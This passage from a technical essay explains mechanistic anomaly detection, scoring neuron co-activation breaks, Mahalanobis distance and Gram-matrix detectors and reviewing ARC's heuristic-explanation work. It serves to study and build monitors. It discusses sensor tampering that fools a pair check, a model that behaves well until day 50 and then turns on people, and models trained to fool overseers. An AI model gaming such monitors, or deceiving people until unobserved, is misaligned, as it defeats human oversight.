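The number of breaks is divided by the number of chances because an input that makes more neurons fire has more chances to break a pair. Sixty breaks in 3,000 chances (2%) are less unusual than 30 breaks in 300 (10%).

The score for rare co-activations works the same way, using a list of pairs that rarely fire together on the trusted set. The monitor adds one for each listed pair in which both neurons are 1. Even a normal input can have tens of thousands of rare co-activations, so judging whether a total is high requires comparing it with the totals on normal inputs.

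For sparse autoencoders, Johnston and colleagues used an even simpler count, the number of features that fire on the new input but never fired on the trusted set. This count doesn't require pairs, and it includes features that the pair record can't handle because it contains no information about their partners.

A score that counts broken pairs gives every listed pair the same weight. A pair that broke on 1 in 100 trusted inputs adds as much to the score as a pair that held through 5,000 joint firings.

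### Adding up surprisal

Surprisal gives more weight to rarer patterns. It is −log₂ of an event's probability, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprisal of 10 bits, because their probability is 1 in 1,024.

To score an input, the monitor checks which of four patterns each pair shows (both fire, only A, only B, or neither), looks up how often that pattern occurred on the trusted set, takes −log₂ of the frequency and adds up the results. For the pair that fired together on 990 of 10,000 trusted inputs, the values are:

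| Pattern | Trusted frequency | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal if A and B were independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 0.099 | 3.3 | 6.6 | −3.3 |
| A without B | 0.001 | 10.0 | 3.5 | +6.5 |
| B without A | 0.001 | 10.0 | 3.5 | +6.5 |
| Neither fires | 0.899 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

A broken pair adds about 10 bits, whereas this pair adds only about 0.5 bits on an average trusted input.

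"Both fire" scores 3.3 bits even though nothing is wrong when A and B fire together. The pattern is surprising only because each neuron fires on a tenth of inputs. An input that activates many rarely used neurons would therefore get a high score even if every neuron fired with its usual partner. The last column corrects for this by subtracting the surprisal that the pattern would have if the neurons were independent. With this correction, a broken pair raises the score by 6.5 bits and an intact pair lowers it by 3.3 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the lift of 9.9.

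A pattern that never occurred on the trusted set has a frequency of zero and therefore infinite surprisal, so one pair could determine the whole score. The usual fix is to add a small number to each count. Adding 0.5 to each of the four pattern counts gives a pattern that never occurred in 10,000 inputs a frequency of 0.5/10,002 and a surprisal of about 14.3 bits.

### Predicting each neuron from the others

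Another approach is to learn from the trusted set how to predict each neuron's activation from all the others. On a new input, the monitor computes the squared error of each prediction, divides it by that neuron's average squared error on held-out trusted inputs, and adds up the results. The division keeps neurons that are always hard to predict from dominating the score. *FRaC* (Noto, Brodley and Slonim, 2011) applies this principle to general anomaly detection, building models of individual features from normal data and treating examples that don't fit those models as anomalous.

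Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set, and their correlation is 0.95. The best straight-line prediction of b is 0.95a, and its average squared error is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If a new input gives (2, 2), the prediction for b is 1.9 and the error is 0.1, so the scaled squared error, which is the squared error divided by 0.0975, is about 0.1. If the input gives (2, −2), the error is 3.9 and the scaled squared error is 156.

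The predictions can be nonlinear and can use more than one other neuron. Suppose neurons A and C each fire on a random half of inputs, independently of each other, and B fires when exactly one of them does. Every pair among the three is then independent, so pairwise statistics don't reveal the relationship. But a flexible enough model can predict B perfectly from A and C together, and its prediction would be wrong on an input where all three fired.

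Prediction error can be small when extreme values agree with each other. If a new input gives (10, 10), both neurons are ten standard deviations from their averages, but the prediction for b is 9.5, so the scaled squared error is only about 2.6.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the average, relative to the usual variances and correlations. If x is the list of activations on the new input, μ the list of averages on the trusted set and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds every variance and covariance, the squared distance is:

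d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The engineer computes μ and Σ once from the trusted set, and the monitor evaluates the formula for each new input. For two rescaled neurons with correlation ρ, it becomes:

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.95, this gives 0.4/0.0975, or about 4.1, at (2, 2), and 15.6/0.0975 = 160 at (2, −2). Each neuron is two standard deviations from its average at both points, so on its own it is equally ordinary at both. A distance that ignored the correlation would be 2² + 2² = 8 for both points.

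We can also write the formula as d² = a² + (b − ρa)²/(1 − ρ²). The first term measures how unusual a is, and the second is the scaled prediction error for b. At (2, −2), they are 4 and 156. Mahalanobis distance therefore includes the prediction error but also increases when values are extreme. At (10, 10), d² is about 103.

In the two-neuron case, the sum a + b varies a lot on the trusted set while the difference a − b hardly varies, so a broken pair shows up as a change in the difference. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, found that such low-variance directions also matter for detecting anomalies in real networks. They took image classifiers already trained on ordinary photographs, recorded the activations on pictures of flawless objects and textures, and used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures with defects.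 They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

With activations from the best layer, the distance reached an AUROC of 0.967. Ignoring the correlations but keeping each feature's variance reduced it to 0.851. Rippel and colleagues then removed the directions in which normal pictures vary least, which together held only 1% of the variance, and the AUROC fell to 0.934. Keeping only those directions gave 0.961. The anomalies in this test were strange pictures rather than strange reasons for an output, but the result shows that the relationships between units can contain information that their separate activations lack.

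Unlike pair counts, Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the choice of axes. Suppose an engineer replaces the activations x with y = Mx, where M is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The average becomes Mμ and the covariance matrix becomes MΣMᵀ. Substituting these into the formula gives:

(x − μ)ᵀ Mᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ M (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrices M and Mᵀ cancel, so the distance is unchanged. This makes it a natural choice for the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary. However, the score no longer identifies a particular pair of neurons to investigate.

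The distance works best when normal activations form one roughly elliptical cloud. Suppose the trusted set contains photographs of dogs, which give activations near (10, 0) for two neurons, and cats, which give activations near (0, 10). The average is (5, 5), so an input with those activations has a distance of zero, even though no trusted photograph produces activations there. Johnston and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which can handle this case. It finds the trusted activations nearest to the new one and checks whether the new one lies in a sparser region than they do.

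### Estimating the covariance from few samples

The formula uses the inverse of Σ, which divides by the variance in each direction, so it exists only if the activations on trusted inputs vary in every direction. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 trusted inputs, the activations have no variance in at least 3,097 directions. ReLU can also cause zero variance, even with plenty of data. Rippel and colleagues found that the version without correlations often failed on activations taken after ReLU, because some features were zero on all the normal pictures.

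The standard remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix Σ̂ with a simple matrix that has equal variances and no correlations:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − λ)Σ̂ + λ(tr(Σ̂)/D)I

Here D is the number of neurons, tr(Σ̂)/D is their average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula for choosing λ from the data, and Rippel and colleagues used that formula.

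Shrinkage makes the distance less sensitive to pairs of neurons that break their usual correlation. In the two-neuron example, λ = 0.1 reduces the correlation from 0.95 to 0.855. The squared distance at (2, 2) rises only from 4.1 to 4.3, but at (2, −2) it drops from 160 to 55. Shrinkage also makes the distance change when one neuron is rescaled, though rotating the axes still has no effect.

Shrinkage seems to improve detection more when data are scarce. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that it worked especially well with only five or ten examples, and that robust estimates consistently beat the plain one. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) used shrinkage to keep the matrix invertible but found that it had limited impact on performance.

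An engineer can also reduce the number of directions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) describes cutting the dimensions of a network's features by up to 90% while keeping 99.5% of what the paper calls their information. But this discards the directions with the least variance, which were the most useful ones in Rippel and colleagues' test. For one of their scores, Johnston and colleagues dropped only the directions in which the trusted data didn't vary at all. This removes less, but the score still misses any anomaly that appears only in those directions.

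For a classifier, a third option is to assume that all classes share one covariance matrix, so a hundred classes provide a hundred times as many samples for estimating it as a single class would. The assumption may be wrong for neurons that fire together on dogs but not on cats.

Bad examples in the trusted set also make the score less reliable, because they increase the variance in the direction where they differ from the rest. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates how such outliers can bring anomalies closer to the normal data by this measure. In the two-neuron example, suppose 1% of trusted inputs lie at (2, −2) or (−2, 2), in equal numbers. The variance along the difference direction rises from 0.05 to about 0.13, and the squared distance at (2, −2) falls from 160 to about 62.

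### Correlating neurons inside a single input

In a convolutional network, a single picture gives hundreds or thousands of activations for each filter, one per position. That is enough to measure how two filters go together on this picture alone. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, built a detector on this idea. They called the set of activations from one filter a channel and arranged a layer's activations in a matrix F, with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is then:

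G = FFᵀ

Its entry for channels A and B is the sum, over all positions, of A's activation times B's. (This is not strictly a correlation, because the calculation doesn't subtract the averages.) Suppose A's activations at four positions are 1, 0, 2 and 0. If B's are the same, the entry is 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 5. If B's are 0, 1, 0 and 2, B fires just as often and as strongly, but the entry is zero because the two channels respond to different parts of the picture.

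The detector works as follows:

1. For each class, run the training pictures that the network assigns to it and record the smallest and largest value of every entry of G.
2. Compute G for a new picture and look up the ranges for the class that the network predicts.
3. Give each entry a deviation of zero if it lies within its range. Otherwise divide the distance to the nearest end of the range by the absolute value of that end.
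4. Add up the deviations in each layer, divide by the layer's average on held-out normal pictures, and add up the layers.

If the range for A and B is 4 to 6, an entry of zero has a deviation of (4 − 0)/4 = 1. Sastry and Oore also raised each activation to powers of up to 10 before multiplying, which gives strong activations more influence. To save time, they used the sum of each row instead of the individual entries, which changed the results by less than half a percentage point.

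Because it uses the predicted class, the detector comes closer than most scores in this section to checking the reason for an output. To count as normal, a picture that the network labels a dog has to produce the internal pattern typical of other pictures with that label. The same calculation should work for a language model, with tokens as positions, although a short prompt has far fewer tokens than a picture has positions.

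Sastry and Oore tested how much of the benefit came from pairs. The diagonal of G contains each channel multiplied by itself, so it describes single channels, while the other entries describe pairs. When 95% of normal pictures passed, the diagonal alone detected 95.4% of unfamiliar pictures on average and the pairs alone detected 95.6%, leaving out tests on two very similar datasets. Pairs therefore added almost nothing when the score was based on ranges. When they instead measured each entry's distance from its average, pairs did better than single channels, at 90.1% against 86.6%, but both were worse than with the ranges.

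The full detector was also much weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are similar datasets of small pictures of everyday things. With a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it detected only about a third of the CIFAR-100 pictures.

### Why pair scores do not simply add up

Adding surprisals is correct for independent events, because their probabilities multiply, but pairs that share a neuron are not independent. Suppose one neuron in a group of 50 falls silent, breaking 49 pairs. At 10 bits per pair, the total is 490 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁹⁰. But if that neuron fails to fire with its group on one trusted input in 1,000, the event's actual surprisal is about 10 bits.

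Dependence also makes a count of broken pairs much more variable. If each of the 8,386,560 pairs in a layer of 4,096 neurons breaks once in 100,000 normal inputs, a normal input has about 84 broken pairs on average, so a single break isn't enough to flag an input. If the breaks were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 9, and an input with 147 breaks would be extremely rare. But suppose breaks come in clusters of 49, as they do when one neuron in a group of 50 that normally fire together doesn't fire. The average is still 84, but the standard deviation is about 64, and roughly a quarter of normal inputs have 147 breaks or more.

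One solution is to select pairs that form a chain, A → B → C and so on, and add their conditional surprisals, −log₂ P(B given A), −log₂ P(C given B) and so on. This gives the correct total if each neuron depends on earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. A layer of 4,096 neurons then contributes 4,095 links instead of 8.4 million pairs, and a neuron that fails to fire with its group affects at most two of them. However, the chain ignores most of the recorded relationships.

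Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix to account for linear dependence between activations, whereas adding up separate prediction errors can count the same deviation twice. For example, a monitor that predicts b from a and a from b scores 156 for each prediction at (2, −2), for a total of 312. Sastry and Oore likewise note that summing the squared distance of each Gram matrix entry from its mean, divided by its variance, amounts to assuming that the entries are independent and normally distributed. They found that the entries did not strictly follow a normal distribution.

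Combining layers raises the same issue, since a deviation in one layer usually carries over into the next. Rippel and colleagues still got an AUROC of 0.948 by adding the distances from all nine levels of their network. The best single level scored 0.967 and the worst 0.603. But an engineer without examples of anomalies can't tell in advance which level is best, so a plain sum may be safer.

### Setting the threshold

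To decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm, the engineer usually starts with an acceptable false positive rate, which is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. The engineer then runs the finished detector on trusted inputs that were not used to record or choose the pairs, and sorts the scores. With 10,000 of these inputs and a target rate of 1%, the threshold is the 100th highest score.

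This procedure works for any score, including one that wrongly treats pairs as independent, because the held-out inputs have the same dependencies as other normal inputs. Dependence can still make the score worse at ranking anomalies above normal inputs. If future normal inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, the chance that one of them scores above the k-th highest of m held-out scores is k/(m + 1), which here is 100/10,001, or about 1%. The actual rate for a given threshold will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2% because the held-out set varies by chance.

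A threshold calculated from theory instead of held-out data can flag far more normal inputs than intended. If the activations of D neurons follow a multivariate normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom, and a standard table gives the value that only 0.3% of normal inputs exceed. When Rippel and colleagues set the threshold this way, the actual false positive rates ranged from 5.8% to 44.7%, depending on the network and on which directions they kept. The version with the highest AUROC had the worst rate. They got these rates only after enlarging the training set with altered copies of the pictures. Without the copies, one version flagged 99.8% of normal pictures.

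The chi-squared distribution is still useful for seeing how the scale of the score changes with the number of neurons. Its mean is D, so a squared distance of 160 is very large for two neurons but very small for 4,096. In the larger layer, d² averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. A pair broken as badly as (2, −2) would raise an otherwise normal input's expected score to about 4,254, but about 4% of normal inputs would exceed that by chance. A score summed over the whole layer can therefore miss a clear break in a single pair unless other neurons change as well.

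A threshold chosen for single tokens can flag too many long texts. If a monitor flags a text when any token's score exceeds the threshold, a false positive rate of 1% per token becomes about 99% for a text of 500 independent tokens. Tokens in a real text are not independent, so the rate would be lower, but probably still far too high. The engineer should instead reduce each held-out text to one number, such as its highest or average token score, and set the threshold on those numbers, preferably using texts of similar length.

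### How many flags are real

Even a good threshold produces mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare enough. Suppose one input in 100,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million inputs, there are 10 anomalies, of which the detector catches nine or ten. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 normal inputs. The share of flags that are real is:

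0.95 × 0.00001 / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00095

That is about one flag in a thousand. For half of the flags to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 105,000. By the 3/N rule used for break rates, confirming a rate that low would take more than 300,000 held-out inputs with no false alarms.

The flags may still be useful. A flagged input is about 95 times as likely to be anomalous as an input picked at random. Operators could therefore send the flagged 1% to a slower and more expensive check, though they could not reasonably shut a system down at every flag.

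AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of anomalies with 1% false positives corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.998. A detector can therefore have an almost perfect AUROC and raise about a thousand false alarms for every anomaly it catches.

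## Why a broken pattern may reveal a different reason

A high anomaly score may mean the model had a different reason for its output, but this depends on why the neurons normally fire together.

### The common-cause argument

If neurons A and B are unrelated and each fires on a tenth of inputs, they will fire together on about one input in a hundred. If they instead fire together on almost a tenth of inputs, something probably links them. The obvious candidate is a common driver that activates both, either a feature of the input or a result computed in an earlier layer. When A fires without B, the driver may well be absent, in which case something else has activated A.

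We can illustrate the strength of this inference with invented numbers. Suppose the driver is present on 10% of inputs and activates A and B with a probability of 0.99 each. When it is absent, each fires with a probability of 0.01. If we know only that A fired, the driver is present with a probability of about 92%. If we also know that B stayed silent, the probability returns to its initial 10%, so one broken pair only cancels the evidence from A. With four silent partners, the probability drops to roughly one in nine million if the partners fail independently.

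It is suspicious when the usual effect appears without its driver. The driver's absence alone isn't suspicious, since in this example it is absent on 90% of normal inputs. Broken pairs should therefore matter most when the neurons lie on the path to the output. If the output doesn't depend on either neuron, a break between them is poor evidence about why the model produced that output.

### Other reasons why neurons fire together

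Some correlations come from the data alone. Suppose a classifier has one neuron for cows and another for grass, with no connection between them and no shared driver in earlier layers. They fire together because most photographs of cows also show grass. Their common cause, farming, lies outside the network. A photograph of a cow on a beach breaks this pattern, although the network recognises the cow as it always does. The break shows that the photograph is unusual, which ordinary anomaly detection could also find.

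Two neurons can also fire together because one feeds the other. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of an image network in which an early curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. This connection doesn't guarantee that the later neuron will fire, because some other neuron might cancel the early one's signal. ARC considers it reasonable to assume that no such neuron exists until someone finds one. If the early neuron fires strongly and the later one doesn't fire, that assumption has probably failed on this input. This kind of break reveals more about the network's computation than the cow on the beach does.

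A few of the millions of neuron pairs in a network will fire together by chance, but counting again on held-out inputs removes most of them.

An engineer can separate these cases by switching neurons off. If switching A off silences B, A feeds B. If switching off an earlier neuron silences both, that neuron is a common driver. If nothing inside the network affects both, the link probably comes from the data. A table of firing frequencies doesn't show which case applies, so the same break rate can mean different things for different pairs.

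### The camera and the scale

Mark Xu of ARC gave a more exact version of the common-cause argument in his interview with Filan. A vault has two sensors, a camera that detects whether something looks like a diamond and a scale that detects whether it weighs as much as one. During training, there is a diamond in the vault half the time, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, they would be on together a quarter of the time. Instead, they are on together half the time, because the diamond triggers both.

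Xu treats "both sensors are on" as a single fact about each input and asks what makes it true. A correlation is a property of many cases, so it makes little sense to ask whether the two sensors are correlated for the normal reason on one input.

In training, both sensors are on only when there is a diamond or when noise makes both misfire at once. Suppose each sensor misfires on 3% of the cases without a diamond, independently of the other. Both then misfire on 0.09% of those cases. Since cases with and without a diamond are equally common, double misfires account for about 0.09% of the occasions on which both sensors are on. An analyst who has to explain 99.9% of these occasions can therefore assume that misfires never coincide, but has to keep the diamond in the explanation because it accounts for nearly all of them.

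Now suppose someone removes the diamond and manipulates the camera and the scale so that both stay on. Each sensor has been turned on by something other than a diamond. Assuming that this never happens removed about a thousandth of the analyst's explanation in training, but it removes the entire explanation on this input. Xu takes such a mismatch as the sign that the sensors agree for a different reason.

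He then added a robber, who never appeared in the model's training, and five levers that cost $1 each to flip. The first three levers together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on the camera's signal and the fifth turns on the scale's. A search for the cheapest way to get both sensors on will choose the last two levers, for $2, over the wall, for $3. A naive detector would flag both plans, because the wall is also new.

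To tell them apart, Xu requires the explanation to account for each sensor separately on the new input, by any mechanism. He then asks whether it must also account for both being on together. With the wall, the explanation for each sensor passes through the diamond. Because of training, the explanation must already include the link between the diamond and the two sensors, so it also implies that both are on. With the other two levers, one mechanism accounts for the camera and another for the scale, and the analyst can leave out why both are on together. The test would therefore allow at least some novel but harmless plans.

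Filan objected that a capable AI could be a common cause. If it wants both sensors to show a diamond and is good at getting what it wants, its intention explains both readings. Xu replied that wanting a result doesn't bring it about, so the explanation has to describe how the action works, which here means manipulating each sensor separately. He admitted he found this part confusing. His reply seems weaker if one action affects both sensors, such as splicing into a cable that carries both signals. But the splice would have explained almost nothing in training, so the analyst could leave it out of the explanation too. In this test, a mechanism's rarity in training counts against it, whether or not it affects the two sensors separately.

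### What a pair check would find

To apply this to a co-activation check, suppose the network predicts both readings and has one unit each for the diamond being in the vault, the camera being on and the scale being on. A 1 means that the unit fires.

| Situation | Diamond | Camera | Scale | Camera–scale pair | Pairs with the diamond unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is present | 1 | 1 | 1 | Intact | Both intact |
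| The diamond is absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Intact | Both intact |
| Someone has tampered with both sensors | 0 | 1 | 1 | Intact | Both broken |

A competent robber would tamper with the camera and the scale so that they still agree, and a monitor that checks only this pair would pass the input. The pattern breaks between the two sensors and the diamond unit. The monitor can detect this break even if nobody has identified the unit as representing a diamond, but only if the network has such a unit and the unit stays inactive when the diamond is gone.

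Two late units that both reflect the final output will usually fire together however the network produced that output. This is a reason to record pairs that link late units to earlier ones, even though pairs within one layer take less space to store.

Xu and Filan also discussed an AI that checks each day whether day 50 has arrived, behaves well until then and turns on people afterwards. If training stops at day 40, a unit that represents "before day 50" fires on every trusted input. Its pairs have a conditional frequency of 1.00 but a lift of 1, so an engineer who uses lift to remove partners that always fire will discard them. The monitor then has no pair that would break when the unit stops firing on day 50. Xu would include the constant in the explanation and flag any input on which it changes. A co-activation check could do something similar by keeping a separate list of units that always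 fire on the trusted set.

### Propagating covariances through a network

ARC's attempt to make "explanation" precise starts from a rule for guessing. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, consider how to estimate the average product of two quantities when nobody knows how they are related. The default guess is E[A]E[B], the product of their averages. If someone then points out a relationship, the estimate becomes:

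E[AB] = E[A]E[B] + Cov(A, B)

If we write each sensor as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, E[AB] is the share of cases in which both are on. The default guess is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The diamond adds a covariance of 0.25, which gives the correct answer of 0.5.

Researchers can use heuristic arguments to point out such relationships. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so the default guess for the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is 1/(ln N)². But if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the same default guess is badly wrong, because one of the two numbers is always even. Unlike a proof, such an estimate always remains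 open to revision.

The simplest version for neural networks, mean propagation, carries only averages from layer to layer and treats any two quantities that are multiplied together as independent. Xu pointed out that this fails as soon as the network squares a quantity that averages zero. Mean propagation predicts 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average of the square is the quantity's variance. The next step is to carry covariances as well. If the inputs to a layer have covariance matrix Σ and the layer's weights are W, the weighted sums have covariance matrix WΣWᵀ.

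Suppose A's weighted sum is 2z + e and B's is 3z + f, where z is a common driver and e and f are independent noise. Their covariance is then 2 × 3 × Var(z), so the weights show how strongly z links the two neurons. An explanation that leaves out z doesn't account for this covariance.

The activation function makes this harder. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give a formula that holds when the weighted sums Zᵢ and Zⱼ follow a joint normal distribution:

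Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ

Here φ is the activation function, k counts up from 1, and the coefficients cₖ depend on φ and on the average and variance of each sum. Take two ReLU neurons whose sums each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.1 between them. The term for k = 1 is ½ × ½ × 0.1 = 0.025. The term for k = 2 adds about 0.0008 and the rest add almost nothing, so the covariance after ReLU is about 0.026. Repeating the two steps layer by layer gives approximate covariances for the whole network without running any inputs through it.

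Wu and colleagues extended this to relationships among three or more neurons and estimated the average output of networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. For the same amount of computing, their method beat running random inputs and averaging the results, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. However, these networks had random weights, and Wu and colleagues note that the covariance between different neurons is then typically of the order of 1/√n, where n is the width, or about 1/16 for 256 neurons. A co-activation check depends on much stronger links, such as pairs that fire together 99% of the time. Networks acquire most of those links in training, so the result shows that the calculation works where there are few strong pairs to explain.

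### Christiano's test

In an appendix to ARC's 2022 post, Christiano proposed a way to use such an explanation on a single input. Suppose there are several separate reasons why the diamond appears safe on the trusted set. Nobody knows which of them are bad, but people have prepared the set carefully enough to believe that the bad ones together account for at most a small share, ε, of the cases. Any collection of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the behaviour could then be the complete collection of good ones. The test works as follows:

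1. Find an explanation for the behaviour on the trusted set.
2. Consider every part of it, or sub-explanation, that still covers at least 1 − ε of that behaviour.
3. On the new input, find the sub-explanation that accounts for the least.
4. If it fails to account for the behaviour, treat the input as anomalous.

For example, suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases for one of three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), a guard stops the thief (9.95%), or someone tampers with the sensors (0.05%). With ε at 0.1%, a sub-explanation can leave out the tampering but neither of the other reasons. Every allowed sub-explanation therefore accounts for a new input where the diamond appears safe because a guard stopped a thief. If it appears safe because of tampering, one of them does not account for it, and the test flags the input.

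When the explanation consists of averages and covariances, a sub-explanation leaves out individual links between them. Suppose tampering occurs in one training case in 10,000, so its variance is about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for the diamond. Tampering contributes only about 0.04% of the covariance between the two sensors. A sub-explanation needs the links from tampering to each sensor to account for the readings on the new input, but it can drop the link from the variance of tampering to the covariance of the sensors. It can't drop the corresponding link for the diamond, which is why Xu claims that the explanation can omit the coincidence but not the diamond.

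The test works only if a sub-explanation has to keep or drop whole mechanisms. If it could drop individual inputs, it could always omit the one being examined, and the result would be meaningless. Christiano also described a possible false alarm. If a billion equally common mechanisms produce the behaviour and ε is one in a billion, a sub-explanation can leave out whichever mechanism a normal input relies on, so every normal input looks anomalous. He considered this manageable, for example by making ε smaller, but a smaller ε requires more confidence that the trusted set is clean.

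### Observed correlations and derived ones

You can't run Christiano's test on a co-activation record because the record doesn't divide a correlation by source. Suppose A and B both read two earlier units, D and T, with weights of 1. If D and T are independent, the covariance between A's and B's weighted sums is Var(D) + Var(T). On the trusted set, D fires half the time and T never does, so the measured covariance is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, with no sign that T is involved. If T later fires while D stays silent, A and B still fire together, so their usual pattern is unbroken. Deriving the covariance from the weights gives a separate term for T, which contributed nothing on the trusted set. Christiano's test can drop that term, so it flags the input.

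ARC's 2026 overview of its research turns this distinction into a strict rule. If a neuron in layer 6 and a neuron in layer 8 are correlated on 100 samples, an analyst should never assume that they are correlated in general. More broadly, ARC counts a method as mechanistic only if it never relies on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC does not trust samples of a model's behaviour because training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them.

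By this standard, the usual way of recording pairs isn't mechanistic. Still, a monitor doesn't need every recorded correlation to continue, since its purpose is to detect when one fails. But it does rely on an intact pair meaning that the same cause is still at work. No number of trusted inputs can establish this for a unit such as T, which never fires on them.

ARC has worked through a small example in which the correlations come entirely from structure. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates feeds eight true-or-false inputs to two halves, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. To measure how well an explanation accounts for this, ARC adds the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once we accept it, both in bits.

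| What the analyst has noticed | Explanation | Remaining | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, which gives TRUE 75% of the time by default | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also make the two halves negatively correlated | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the third row, the correlation between corresponding points in the two halves is −1 at the first layer, then −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. The final correlation raises the estimated chance of TRUE only from 75% to about 78%, so noticing the NOT gates is barely worth the effort. In the last row, one half is the exact negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true.

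This accounting can be used to judge a co-activation record as an explanation. For a group of 50 neurons that fire together, listing a correlation for every pair takes far more bits than stating that one driver activates all 50. ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation when nothing shorter exists, as may be true of facts a model has memorised. A list of correlations would be acceptable on the same terms, but a shorter explanation usually exists when the neurons share a driver.

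### Facts that nobody can derive

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains why he became sceptical of the programme and questions whether explanations of this kind can exist for real models. One of his main worries is that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. When GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", the full explanation includes an American election and everything that led up to it. Inside the network, the pairing is just a fact about the training text, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity.

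An explanation therefore has to take some facts as given. But if it can assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", it might also assume that the model behaves well when people ask it to, which could conceal deception. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which facts an explanation may assume. Looking for the deepest available explanation would not help either. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity accounts for both. A search rewarded for connecting them could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

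ARC replied in the comments in 2026 that its position had changed. It had once been willing to leave some logical facts unexplained, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. It now aims to explain everything purely computational and to learn facts from samples only when they concern the data. Among those facts, it prefers simpler ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts should rule out the second as a starting point.

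ARC's 2026 overview suggests a practical way to make the same division. Analysts can't work out from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships, so they have to measure it. ARC is willing to learn this from samples because nature, unlike the model, has not been trained in a way that might reward deceiving people. For a pair of neurons, A and B, the analyst would measure how features of the input vary together, then use the weights to calculate how A and B should vary together. This would separate two sources of correlation that a co-activation record combines. The cow and grass neurons would get their correlation from the measured data, while a pair with a common driver inside the network would get at least part of its correlation from the weights.

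The reply makes it clearer where the line falls, but it also makes the task larger, since ARC now has to explain all of a model's computation. ARC acknowledged that the change moves the difficulty to earlier steps. The reply is a plausible answer to Matolcsi's objection in principle, but it has not been demonstrated. ARC has not yet tested the division on a trained model, and the overview says that its researchers have spent very little time on real data.

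### Where ARC's work stands

ARC once described its plan as three tasks: define explanations, find them for important behaviours, and check whether a particular case of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, it expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months, and considered the search for explanations the likely main risk. The check, which corresponds to mechanistic anomaly detection, has not gone as hoped. According to the 2026 overview, nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. The researcher who wrote the overview could not describe how the check would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many colleagues remained optimistic. The work is mostly on hold.

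ARC is instead trying to understand why models perform well at all. Its guiding conjecture is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimate no worse than sampling, at least for typical random networks of that type. Wu and colleagues' results support this for one simple type, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve on their algorithms. For trained networks, researchers must also identify structure as training adds it and supply it to the estimator. According to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

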